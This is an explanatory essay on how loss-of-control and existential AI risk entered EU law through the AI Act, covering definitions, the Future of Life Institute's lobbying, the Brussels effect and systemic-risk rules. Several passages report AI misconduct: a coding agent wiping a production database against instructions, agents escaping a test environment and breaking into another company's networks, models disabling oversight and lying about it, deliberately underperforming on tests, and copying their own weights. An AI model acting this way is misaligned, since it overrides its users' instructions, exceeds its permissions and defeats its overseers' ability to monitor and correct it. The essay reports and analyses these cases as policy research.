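# Existential risk from AI as a policy agenda in the EU: the turn to regulation and the dispute over loss of control

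## Loss of control, existential risk and how the EU regulates AI

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Alan Turing, I. J. Good and Norbert Wiener all raised this worry in the early decades of computing. Some people who share it today have put much of their political effort into European Union law, especially the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. According to the European Commission's *AI Act* page, the Act is the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. It requires companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models (those that can do many different tasks, such as the models behind chatbots) to assess and reduce large-scale risks. A voluntary Code of Practice lists loss of control as one of those risks.

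Whether such a law can cover the scenarios these people fear depends first on what "loss of control" means, and official documents define it differently.

### What counts as losing control

Loss of control is a situation in which humans can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down an AI system, a definition close to the Code's wording. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, uses a stricter definition, under which AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control and regaining control must be extremely costly or impossible.

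The gap matters in practice. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, compared the Code's definition with similar wording in the Safety Report's 2025 edition. In one of their test cases, a coding system wiped an entire production database after being explicitly told to change nothing. This arguably already meets the Code's definition, since the user could not reliably direct the system. It falls far short of the Safety Report's definition because people easily regained control.

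It helps to keep three events apart.

An agent (an AI system that takes actions on a computer with little supervision) can exceed its permitted scope. In July 2026, without any human's knowledge or approval, OpenAI's agents exploited vulnerabilities in the company's internal testing environment, reached the open internet and got into the networks of another AI company, Hugging Face. *On the Loose* (2026), a commentary on the incident from the Foundation for American Innovation, counts this as an early example of an AI system that has "gone rogue". But the agents never copied their own weights, the numbers that make up a neural network, out of OpenAI's infrastructure. They kept running on the company's machines, so presumably the company could switch them off once it noticed.

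A developer can be unable to stop a system, but only under demanding conditions, for example if a copy is running on hardware the developer does not control or the system can resist a shutdown. Bengio and colleagues found that models could not reliably complete key steps of self-replication, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing. In at least one laboratory study, though, researchers presented files to a model as its own weights, and the model copied them to new servers.

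Permanently losing control of an AI system is different from an irreversible global outcome. A developer might never regain control of a system, yet the damage could stay local, as with a computer worm that nobody fully eradicated. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) distinguish losing control of an AI system from losing control over what people care about, such as a reliable food supply. They observe that other writers often imply that the first leads to losing influence over the world, but don't make clear how this would happen concretely. Much of the disagreement about existential risk concerns this unexplained step.

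A bad global outcome can also come about without any agent breaking a rule. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines loss of control to include humans passively ceding control, as well as AI systems actively undermining it. Chin and colleagues go further and argue that disruption alone can cause people to lose varying degrees of control to AI far below superhuman level.

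Stix and colleagues propose a scale that grades loss of control by its severity and by how hard the harm is to interrupt, which they call persistence. "Deviation" covers events that are fairly easy to contain and cost less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government risk assessment. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage and is hard, but possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, with extinction as the example. To fill in the scale, they reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of them detailed enough for a cost estimate. Four of the 12 end in human extinction, though the researchers caution that extinction may be overrepresented because it is unusually easy to quantify. This literature is thin for a risk that regulators now require companies to assess.

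### Why a capable system might resist correction

The classic argument concerns the active kind of loss of control. It runs roughly as follows.

1. Developers do not write a model's goals into it line by line. They train it on some measurable stand-in for what they want, and the stand-in can be wrong. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers.
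2. Even a good stand-in can teach the wrong lesson. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.
3. For almost any goal, it is useful to keep running, to have more resources and to avoid interference. A system that pursues a goal competently enough will therefore tend towards self-preservation and resistance to correction, even if nobody trained it for either. The name for this is instrumental convergence.
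4. A system can only act on such a tendency if it has the necessary abilities, among them concealing its behaviour from monitors and carrying out long plans.
5. It also needs an opening. Someone must have deployed it where it can reach important infrastructure, or given it permission to run code or move money.
6. For the outcome to be existential, human attempts at recovery must then fail everywhere and for good.

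None of this requires malice or consciousness, but every step must hold, and the evidence is weaker for the later steps. Researchers have observed goals going wrong in small systems, as with the coin. They have also demonstrated resistance to oversight in the laboratory, where some models told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. Others scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that high scores would trigger restrictions. The case for failed recovery is still only theoretical.

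*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) reviews the laboratory evidence, grading 19 recent studies against eight properties that would make a system hard to control, such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged whether each study measured the property it claimed to measure, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether the result would carry over to real use. The overall verdict is that loss of control is "weakly plausible", which is a grade for the quality of the evidence, not a probability. No study scored high on carrying over to real use. Strategic deception had the broadest support, while the two studies on autonomous replication had conflicting results.

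Several of these researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so hostility is unlikely to explain their modest verdict. They note that their sample probably leans towards striking positive results, but it also includes no systems newer than mid-2025. For the most dangerous properties, they doubt that realistic evidence can be obtained at all, because no responsible researcher would set up the experiment. A regulator who waits for strong proof may therefore get it only after a loss of control has occurred.

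Uuk and colleagues rate situational awareness, a model's ability to use information about itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". In the Safety Report, however, Bengio and colleagues write that leading models are starting to show instances of it reliably, for example by identifying a prompt as a test. The difference is probably due in part to method. Uuk and colleagues score studies lower where a model may only have memorised facts about itself, and they concede that more generous scoring could reverse this rating.

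### The sceptical reply

The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They deny that AI is akin to a separate species and consider "superintelligence", as usually conceived, incoherent. In their view, AI is a tool that people can keep under control without technical breakthroughs or drastic policy.

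Much of their case rests on how slowly AI is adopted. A new AI method changes the world only after someone has built products on it and organisations have reorganised around them, which took decades with electricity. Adoption is slower still where mistakes have serious consequences. Their example is a commercial tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in the vendor's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. They also count the AI Act's strict requirements on high-risk uses among the things already slowing adoption. As AI advances, they expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling it. They present all this as their median expectation and give no probabilities.

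In May 2026 Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, that their argument from slow adoption does not cover misuse, since an attacker need not wait for organisations to adopt anything. The same seems true of an agent that breaks out of its developer's own test environment. Hugging Face did not have to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to enter its networks. For loss of control, the sceptical case therefore rests mostly on the claim that people can keep capable systems in check whether or not those systems have the right goals. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* directly disputes that claim, along with the supposed speed limits and the dismissal of superintelligence.

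Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning defences spread across society, to what they call extraordinary intervention. An intervention is more extraordinary the more it restricts activity before any harm has occurred, burdens people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Kapoor and Narayanan had misuse in mind, but EU rules on loss of control can be judged by the same criteria. These rules are precautionary, yet they fall on the company whose own system would do the damage, and they went through the ordinary legislative process.

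In their review, Bengio and colleagues write that expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control "varies greatly". They trace the disagreement to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. Some experts consider the scenarios implausible, while others take seriously outcomes as severe as extinction. They leave the dispute open, describing loss of control as "a risk with uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity".

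It also contains the judgment that current systems lack the capabilities for such scenarios, partly because agents failed on longer tasks and lost track of their progress. That judgment rests on evidence published before December 2025, and parts of it are now out of date. By May 2026 Kapoor, Narayanan and three co-authors, who are skeptical of company claims, saw mounting evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck or confused.

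### How an EU regulation comes about

A regulation is the strongest form of EU legislation. It applies directly in all 27 member states, whereas a directive needs a national law in each country to carry it out. Most regulations, including the AI Act, go through the ordinary legislative procedure.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, writes the proposal for a law. The proposal then goes to the European Parliament, which EU citizens elect directly, and to the Council, made up of national ministers. Both can ask the Commission for a proposal, but neither can introduce one itself. Each works out its own version of the text. In the Parliament, committees draft amendments and the full house votes on them. In the Council, a text normally needs the support of at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

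Negotiators from the Parliament and the Council then meet, with the Commission taking part, to merge the versions. These three-way talks, called trilogues, take place behind closed doors and produce much of the final wording. Both the Parliament and the Council must then approve the same text. Over several years, the procedure gives both supporters and opponents of a change several chances to influence the law.

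### Product-safety law and its trigger

The AI Act borrows its structure from EU product safety law. A toy manufacturer, for instance, must make sure that a toy meets the legal safety requirements before selling it in the EU, keep documents that prove this, and put the CE mark on the toy. Technical standards set out the details. If a toy turns out to be dangerous, national authorities can order the company to withdraw or recall it. The duties attach to a product when someone places it on the market, which means making it available in the EU for the first time.

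For AI systems, the Act sorts uses into four levels of risk. It bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications or steers a surgical robot, carry the heaviest duties, and most other uses carry few or none. Loss of control fits badly into this scheme, because the danger lies in what a model can do and not in the purpose for which a customer buys it. The Act deals with it in a separate set of rules for general-purpose models, which apply to the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. "Systemic risk" is the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most capable of these models. (Bengio and colleagues use the same words for something else, the effects of widespread AI use on society, and file loss of control under malfunctions.)

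The EU's rules apply when a product is placed on the European market, so a company in California with no factory or office in Europe still has to comply if it wants European customers. This approach assumes that a product becomes dangerous to the public when it leaves the factory. That is reasonable for toys, but an AI system can cause harm before it is released, as happened when agents in an internal test broke into Hugging Face.

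### Timeline of the AI Act

- **April 2021:** The Commission publishes its proposal. It contains no specific rules for general-purpose AI models.
- **December 2022:** The Council agrees on its version.
- **June 2023:** The Parliament votes on its version.
- **December 2023:** Negotiators reach a political agreement in the three-way talks.
- **March and May 2024:** The Parliament and then the Council approve the final text.
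- **August 2024:** The Act enters into force, with most duties to follow in stages.
- **February 2025:** The first eight bans take effect.
- **August 2025:** Duties on providers of general-purpose AI models begin to apply.
- **August 2026:** The Commission gains the power to enforce those duties, including by fines.
- **December 2026:** A ninth ban, on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate imagery or child sexual abuse material, takes effect. Legislators added it through an amending law, the AI Omnibus.

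## The campaign to bring general-purpose AI into the AI Act

Because the Commission's proposal of April 2021 regulated uses of AI, a company selling software that ranks job applicants would have had heavy duties, while the company that built the language model underneath would have had none. This was a deliberate choice. Schyns (2023), in *The Lobbying Ghost in the Machine*, cites minutes of Council meetings at which the Commission explained that it had seen no need to define general-purpose AI "as only high-risk use is regulated". (Camille Schyns wrote for Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU law.)

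Most loss-of-control scenarios involve the systems that this draft left out. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) spent the next two years trying to have them included, and said very little to legislators about extinction during that time.

### Why lobby in Brussels?

Max Tegmark, an MIT academic, founded FLI in 2014 to work on risks that could end or ruin humanity's future. Its donors have included Elon Musk and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. According to a late 2022 Politico report summarised by NEWS.am, FLI opened its Brussels office in mid-2021 and had a team of three there.

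Mark Brakel, a former Dutch diplomat, and Risto Uuk, a policy researcher, started the campaign. In *AMA*, a January 2022 question-and-answer thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, they listed reducing "the (existential) risk of increasingly powerful artificial intelligence" as one of their two European priorities. They explained that they had picked the AI Act because it was the first AI law from any major regulator and could influence other regulators. A binding text had already been proposed, so they only had to persuade people that it should cover more, not that a law was needed.

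Market size was another reason. In their *FLI Position Paper* for the final negotiations, Brakel and Uuk (2023) called the EU "the world's largest affluent consumer base" and argued that access to it gives foreign companies an incentive to follow EU rules.

The United States, where most of the leading developers are based, offered much less opportunity for regulation. Schyns describes its policy at the time as a set of voluntary frameworks. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Siegmann and Anderljung thought the US unlikely to adopt stricter AI rules than the EU. They pointed out that risk regulation had become a partisan issue there since the 1990s, and that a 2020 White House budget office memorandum told federal agencies to avoid a precautionary approach to AI.

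One participant on the forum asked whether the EU was worth the effort, given that it is not an AI superpower. FLI's team replied that this was an important argument, but that the EU could still play a major role through the spread of its rules abroad, its policy experiments and its place in the semiconductor supply chain. Even if other regions mattered more in absolute terms, they argued, so few people worked on EU policy that one more could achieve a lot. They added that Europeans were better placed to do this work in Brussels than to "try to become Americans".

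It is hard to dispute the objection's premise that there was little frontier AI development inside the EU for its regulators to supervise. Figures that Brakel and Uuk themselves cite in their 2023 paper support it. According to these figures, London has more AI talent than Paris, Berlin, Madrid and Amsterdam combined, and OpenAI has 25 times the advanced computing capacity of the whole United Kingdom. Brakel and Uuk use the figures to argue that Europe lags because it lacks money and talent, so weakening the law would not help it catch up.

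Other participants raised narrower doubts. One cited a study of 2,200 Commission proposals, which suggested that a proposal from the department behind the AI Act had a 40–55% chance of becoming law unchanged. On those odds, about half of attempts to amend such a proposal fail. Another asked what FLI expected from the EU on security, which national governments largely control. Brakel agreed and said that FLI therefore campaigned in national capitals for a treaty on autonomous weapons. So even a successful AI Act campaign would not cover military AI, and the Council later wrote exemptions for national security into its draft.

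The most important argument here is that EU rules would spread abroad. Without that spread, FLI would have been making AI products sold to Europeans safer, which is worthwhile but has little to do with extinction.

### The Brussels effect, step by step

The legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect in a 2012 article and developed the idea in a 2020 book. The term describes how EU rules spread beyond the EU because companies find it cheaper to follow them everywhere. Bradford gives five conditions for this. The EU market must be large. The EU must have the expertise to write good rules and the power to punish violations. Its rules must be stricter than those elsewhere. The customers or companies concerned must not be able to escape the rules easily by moving. It must also be costly for companies to follow the rules only in the EU.

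Siegmann and Anderljung adapted this to AI while the Act was still a draft. They break the effect down into two decisions a company makes.

First, a company decides whether to stay in the EU, and it has more to lose by leaving if it earns more there. Siegmann and Anderljung estimate that the EU makes up at least 15% of the world AI market, and two of their three methods gave 20% or slightly more.

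If a company stays in the EU market, it decides whether to sell the version that meets EU rules everywhere or to keep a second version for the rest of the world. A second version doesn't have to meet the EU's requirements, but the company then has to build and maintain two products. This is especially expensive if the rules force a change early in development, such as in how the company trains the model. The Brussels effect occurs when the company stays and sells the EU-compliant version everywhere.

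Governments may then adopt similar rules. Some copy the EU's text because they expect it to be well made. Others act under pressure from companies that already meet the EU's rules and want their local competitors to face the same costs. Siegmann and Anderljung found only one EU regulation that had clearly spread through such pressure, so there is little evidence for this part of the theory.

The effect doesn't occur in every industry. EU rules on chemicals changed products worldwide because the big chemical companies sell worldwide. EU rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell only in their own region. AI looks more like chemicals in this respect.

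Siegmann and Anderljung expected an effect for general-purpose models in some cases, depending on whether compliance required changes to a model's early training and whether the final Act covered such models at all. In August 2022 the Act's coverage of these models was still undecided, and that was the question FLI was working on.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year in the EU and €8 billion elsewhere, before compliance costs. Testing and documenting its model to EU standards costs €150 million a year, regardless of how many customers it has. The required safeguards also make the model refuse some requests that customers would pay for, which reduces earnings by 1% wherever the company sells that version. Maintaining a second version costs €300 million a year.

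| Choice | Earned in the EU | Earned elsewhere | Fixed costs | Left over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comply everywhere | €1.98bn | €7.92bn | €0.15bn | €9.75bn |
| Separate EU version | €1.98bn | €8.00bn | €0.45bn | €9.53bn |
| Leave the EU | €0 | €8.00bn | €0 | €8.00bn |

The company complies everywhere because a separate version would recover €80 million outside the EU but cost €300 million. Leaving the EU market is far worse, and would be the best choice only if testing and documentation cost more than €1.9 billion a year.

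If the safeguard is instead a filter that the company can switch on for European users alone, a second version costs only €20 million. Offering a separate version then leaves the company €9.81 billion, €60 million more than complying everywhere, so the rest of the world gets the model without the filter. The EU market is as large and the rule as strict as before, and the outcome changes only because the company can more easily confine compliance to Europe.

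How much an EU law can do about loss of control depends partly on which of its rules spread beyond Europe. A developer that must test its model for dangerous abilities will usually test the one model it sells everywhere, and it can't confine what it learns to Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung likewise expected requirements on risk management, record-keeping, robustness and cybersecurity to spread well, but outright bans to spread badly, because a ban only takes a product off the European market. The Brussels effect is therefore weakest for the kind of rule that someone who fears extinction might most want, one that stops a dangerous model altogether.

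### Delaying or withholding a release

A company can also release a model in Europe later than elsewhere, or release only part of it. In the invented example, leaving costs the developer at least €1.5 billion a year compared with either way of staying. Delaying a new model by three months costs much less, because European customers keep paying for the old one. If the delay loses the company a tenth of one quarter's EU earnings, it costs €50 million. Siegmann and Anderljung mention slower European releases as a possible response to regulation, but their model of the company's decision includes only staying and leaving.

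Threats to leave have not always been serious. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said his company might stop operating in the EU if it could not comply with the Act, but a few days later he said it had no plans to leave. Companies have more often withheld particular products or features. Apple kept its "Apple Intelligence" features off European iPhones until spring 2025 and blamed the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for large platforms. When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, its terms barred people and companies based in the EU from using the models directly, although Europeans could still use products that others had built on them.

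Both cases show that a large company can forgo some business in Europe for months without leaving. That gives developers some leverage over European governments, which do not want their own firms to get new models late. The cases are weak evidence about the AI Act's rules on dangerous models, because Apple's dispute was over a different law and the duties on providers of general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025.

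Withholding a model from Europe also fails to protect Europeans from loss of control, even though it lets the developer avoid the EU's duties. Keeping an unsafe toy out of Europe protects European children from it, but an agent based on a withheld model can still break into a European network from a data centre in California.

### What FLI asked for

In March 2022 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) set out its demands in *Recommendations for a Future-Proof AI Act* (2022). The paper covers ten topics, starting with general-purpose systems and then manipulation. Most of the rest concern enforcement, such as protection for whistleblowers and a right for citizens to complain. On 21 March Tegmark spoke by video link at a European Parliament hearing. Jones (2022), in *FLI March 2022 Newsletter*, reports that the draft at the time would have exempted general-purpose systems altogether, and that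 Tegmark asked legislators to apply at least Article 15, on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, to them.

Two months later, FLI offered ready-made legal text in the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022). It proposed a definition and three new articles. Under these, providers of general-purpose systems would have to:

- comply fully with Article 15, and with the other requirements for high-risk systems "to the fullest extent possible"
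- assess how people might foreseeably misuse their systems, and check regularly for new risks
- have an independent inspection body examine their quality management and technical documentation before they put a system on the market.

The original developer would normally count as the provider, even if another company built the final product.

FLI mainly argued that the law should not put every duty on companies that build products on general-purpose AI, because they may be unable to fulfil them. A small European company that builds on an American model did not choose the model's training data and cannot see inside it. A single general-purpose system can also underlie several hundred products, so one flaw affects them all. FLI took much of this argument from ALLAI, an organisation that works on responsible AI, and supported it with examples of harms that had already occurred. GPT-3, an early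 OpenAI language model, had shown anti-Muslim bias, and a chatbot built on it had told a person to commit suicide.

In this paper, FLI came closest to raising loss of control when it remarked that such systems often surprise their own developers, as GPT-3 had by learning to write simple computer programs.

In October 2022 ten organisations sent members of the Parliament an open letter, *Call for better protections of people affected at the source* (2022). FLI signed it alongside Access Now, European Digital Rights and the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, digital and civil rights groups with no particular interest in extinction. FLI's website lists the institute as the letter's author, under the title *Civil society letter GPAIS October 2022*. The signatories went further than FLI had in May, because they wanted providers to meet *all* the requirements for high-risk systems, however they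 made their systems available. Companies using a system for a high-risk purpose would keep the duties that depend on that purpose, such as human oversight. The letter listed extremist content, encouragement of self-harm, bias and leaks of personal data as harms, but not extinction or loss of control.

By July 2023, ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI famous, and Brakel and Uuk wrote more openly about dangerous capabilities. They began their negotiating paper with warnings from prominent AI researchers and wanted the Act to cover systems that can take actions or plan over long periods. They mentioned chemical, biological and cyber weapons and, in passing, failures of "alignment", meaning systems that do not pursue what their developers intended. They proposed that accredited auditors test models for dangerous capabilities and for risks to society as a whole, and that developers not be allowed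 to deploy a model until an auditor approved it. They also wanted providers to check who their customers were and whether they used the model as declared, much as banks do.

The earlier silence on extinction may have been partly tactical, but Brakel and Uuk had given another reason on the forum. They said that many academics and officials in the EU did not think much about the long-term effects of AI, but that this difference in outlook mattered little in practice, because someone who worries about bias today has reason to worry more about bias in a more powerful system. Brakel made the same argument to Politico, describing plane crashes caused by autopilots as "AI safety failures today" that could get worse as systems grow more powerful.

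The approach won FLI allies and got its arguments heard. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German conservative MEP Axel Voss, told Politico that FLI's people were pragmatic and knew the law and the technology, though "sometimes a bit too worried". The drawback was that Article 15 and the other high-risk requirements were written for products like hiring software. A model could be accurate, robust against errors and secure against hackers, and still resist its developer's attempts to shut it down.

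### Allies with different fears

Others wanted much the same rules without sharing FLI's worries. In April 2023 seven people published the *GPAI Policy Brief*: Amba Kak and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, Alex Hanna and Timnit Gebru of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), Maximilian Gahntz of the Mozilla Foundation, and two academics. More than 50 people and institutions signed it. Gebru had earlier led an AI ethics team at Google. Schyns writes that Google fired her after she published a paper on the harms of large language models.

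They argued that these models had already done wide-ranging harm, and that a company using a model cannot undo its developer's choices about data and design. They therefore wanted the law to cover development as well as use, to define general-purpose AI more broadly than chatbots, and to prevent developers from avoiding responsibility with a standard legal disclaimer. FLI asked for the same. In Mozilla Foundation's *AI experts say GPAI poses serious risk*, Kak called for the Act to treat general-purpose models as high-risk.

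The two camps differed over testing. FLI wanted auditors to run models through a range of benchmarks and issue certificates. Kak and her co-authors warned legislators against endorsing narrow evaluation methods, which could turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise. They were writing about bias and similar harms, but the warning applies at least as much to loss of control, where researchers do not yet agree on how to measure the relevant abilities. Mozilla's president, Mark Surman, also said that regulation should not be "distracted by hype", an early sign of the later dispute over whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms.

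This disagreement about reasons mattered less to legislators than the agreement on the text, because an MEP who dismissed extinction risk as science fiction could vote for the same amendment as one who did not.

### The companies' case against

Google, Microsoft and OpenAI argued that the law should regulate uses of AI rather than the underlying models. At a Google-sponsored Politico conference in April 2022, a Google vice-president said that general-purpose models should not have to meet the rules for high-risk systems. In a paper for the Commission that July, Google wrote that several of these rules "would be difficult or impossible to meet in practice" for such models. Microsoft told the Czech presidency of the Council that nobody can comply with high-risk requirements without knowing what a tool is for. The US government made similar points in an informal paper to the same presidency.

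TIME reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although customers could put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI was publicly asking for regulation at the time. Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all travelled to Europe to meet commissioners and heads of state.

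The companies had a lot of access to MEPs. Schyns counted 1,012 meetings about AI that MEPs had recorded by mid-January 2023. Companies and trade associations accounted for 56% of them, and Google alone had 28 meetings. FLI was not among the ten organisations with the most meetings. The count is incomplete because most MEPs did not have to report their meetings. The Council published no comparable data.

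Microsoft's objection shows that the high-risk rules fit general-purpose models badly. The rules require, for example, that training data be representative, and nobody can judge that without knowing which people the system will be used on. FLI had partly conceded this in May 2022 with its phrase "to the fullest extent possible". But a developer can still test a model's capabilities without knowing how customers will use it.

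### What the Council and the Parliament adopted

The Slovenian presidency of the Council first put an article on general-purpose systems into the draft in November 2021, and in 2022 the French presidency proposed actual requirements. Minutes that Schyns obtained show that some governments welcomed this while others insisted that the Act should not cover such systems at all.

The Council's position of December 2022 was a compromise between them. It covered general-purpose AI, broadly defined, but left the Commission to decide after a consultation which of the high-risk rules would apply and how. That put off the hardest question by at least a year and a half. Providers would assess for themselves whether their systems met the rules, without the independent inspection that FLI wanted. They could also escape their duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in the system's instructions, unless they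 had good reason to expect misuse. Brakel and Uuk called this an unacceptable loophole, and it was close to the legal disclaimer that Kak and her co-authors had warned about.

The Parliament was just as divided. According to Schyns, the Greens and the Left proposed treating any system without a fixed use as high-risk, while the right-wing ECR group wanted general-purpose systems left out of the Act unless someone adapted them for a particular use. The liberal Renew group, whose position Schyns considers close to that of the big technology companies, would have made the original developers comply only with the article on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Tegmark had asked for the same article a few months earlier, in March 2022, as FLI's minimum demand.

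In June 2023 the Parliament adopted separate duties on governance, reporting and transparency for providers of "foundation models", its term for general-purpose models on which others can build. In February Schyns had still expected the Parliament to postpone the matter, as the Council had done. The Parliament did not label foundation models high-risk as such. It also proposed an AI Office that would hold regular talks with developers and publish annual reports on these models.

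Politico credited FLI with influencing some of the most disputed parts of the Act. FLI was early, since Tegmark spoke to the Parliament eight months before ChatGPT came out. But the Slovenian and French presidencies, ALLAI and the rights groups were all pushing for the same change, and Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* credits the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 with putting the issue "squarely on the political agenda". Plausibly, FLI and its allies had legal text ready when ChatGPT led legislators to look for some. Without ChatGPT, the Council's postponement might well have stood.

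FLI did not get its mandatory independent inspections from either institution. The two texts also left a gap in when the rules would apply. Almost everything FLI had requested, and everything in the Council's rules for general-purpose AI, would bind a company only if it wanted to put a system on the European market. In their July 2023 paper, Brakel and Uuk made one request that would apply earlier, asking that developers tell the AI Office about their release plans while a system was still under development.

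## The AI Act's rules for models with systemic risk

By autumn 2023 the Parliament and the Council both wanted some rules for general-purpose AI, but they had not agreed which models to cover or how strict the rules should be. In October the negotiators considered sorting models into tiers. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte*, the top tier was for "very capable foundation models" that go beyond the state of the art and "may not yet be fully understood". Independent auditors would vet these models regularly, and their developers would need a strong strategy for reducing risks. The Future Society, a policy organisation, estimated that about ten companies would fall into this tier.

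FLI had been asking for independent checks since 2022, so the plan came close to what it wanted. Attitudes in Brussels had also changed. Less than five years earlier, according to Corporate Europe Observatory, nobody took the ethics professor Thomas Metzinger seriously when he sat on a Commission expert group and proposed red lines for AI that people can no longer understand and control.

### The dispute of November and December 2023

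The big American companies tried to narrow the plan. Google wanted the negotiators to reject the top tier, which it compared to checking how a factory builds a car instead of crash-testing the car. The comparison is odd, because testing a finished model for dangerous abilities is a kind of crash test. Microsoft accepted rules for the most capable models, as long as there were none for weaker ones. It had already asked governments to drop references to independent experts and to exempt models that are not on the market.

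The more serious threat to the plan came from inside Europe. France wanted its own AI industry and was counting on Mistral AI, a start-up of 18 people that had raised €105 million four weeks after its founding. Cédric O, a former French digital minister and by then a co-founding adviser to Mistral, wrote that the Parliament's text would effectively ban European language models. He also helped start an open letter in which 150 European companies warned of disproportionate costs. Germany also had a start-up, Aleph Alpha, which had recently raised $500 million, and the German government moved towards the French position.

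In November France, Germany and Italy opposed any binding rules for foundation models. They wanted developers to follow codes of conduct instead and to publish model cards, short documents in which a developer describes its own model. The Parliament's negotiators walked out of a meeting over this. European elections were due the following year, so a long deadlock could have prevented the Act from passing.

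In *Protect the EU AI Act*, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) replied to the three governments, which had argued that the law regulates no other product at the level of the model. FLI answered that OpenAI charges for access to its models, which makes them products, and that few other products can provide instructions for making malware or spreading a pathogen. In FLI's view, codes of conduct had already failed once, when X (formerly Twitter) left the EU's code on disinformation and the Commission could do nothing. Model cards, which Google researchers had introduced in 2019 and much of the industry already used, rely on what developers report about their own models. FLI also pointed out that the European Digital SME Alliance, which represented 45,000 businesses, did not want the burden to fall on companies that build applications. European industry was therefore split between the few firms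 that build large models and the many that depend on them.

Extinction is absent from this reply as well. FLI came closest with the remark that no other product "can autonomously deceive users".

The dispute ended on 8 December 2023. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes the 36-hour negotiating session as unprecedented. The Parliament approved the final text in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions.

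Under the two-tier compromise, every provider of a general-purpose model has documentation duties, and providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks. The three governments therefore did not get self-regulation, but the compulsory audits of the October plan were dropped. Instead, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114* page, providers must test their models, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". Codes survived in a different role, as a way for providers to show that they meet their legal duties. A provider that does not use a code of practice for this must satisfy the Commission in some other way.

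*The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI* (Wang 2025), an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, attributes the weakening of the Act to European start-ups. In its account, legislators resisted the American companies until June 2023, then gave way within six months once Mistral and Aleph Alpha had their own governments speaking for them. The timing fits, but the American companies had probably won a concession before the start-ups joined in. In March 2023 the Parliament's two lead negotiators wanted to treat systems like ChatGPT as high-risk. MEPs recorded 67 meetings about AI that month, the most of any month that year, and by June the Parliament had dropped the idea.

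### What counts as a systemic risk

The legal definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 51* quotes in full, has several parts.

- The risk must be specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.
- It must have a significant impact on the EU market. This can be because of the models' reach, or because of actual or "reasonably foreseeable" harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
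- It must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning from the model to the products that other companies build on it, and on to their users.

Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 111* defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. This definition ranks models against each other and does not measure how dangerous they are. Some models would therefore qualify even if every frontier model were harmless, and a model can drop out of the leading group without becoming any safer. The European Commission defends this approach in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), where it expects the list of such models to change as the technology advances and as society possibly adapts to it.

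Whether loss of control fits the definition depends mainly on whether the harm is reasonably foreseeable, since extinction would obviously harm society as a whole. A provider could cite the review by Uuk and colleagues, which found loss of control only "weakly plausible" on the laboratory evidence, and argue that nobody could reasonably foresee it. Since July 2026 that argument has been difficult to make about agents that leave their test environment, but a provider could still make it about a permanent and global loss of control.

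The value chain condition is also awkward. It fits FLI's example of a flaw that hundreds of products inherit from one model, but an agent that escapes from its developer's own computers has not passed through any value chain. The condition is probably best read as requiring only that the risk could spread this way, as it could if the same model later went into products. But the drafters clearly had products in mind.

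### Control and alignment in Recital 110

The Act mentions loss of control in Recital 110 but not in its articles on systemic risk. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs at the start of an EU law in which the legislators explain their reasons.

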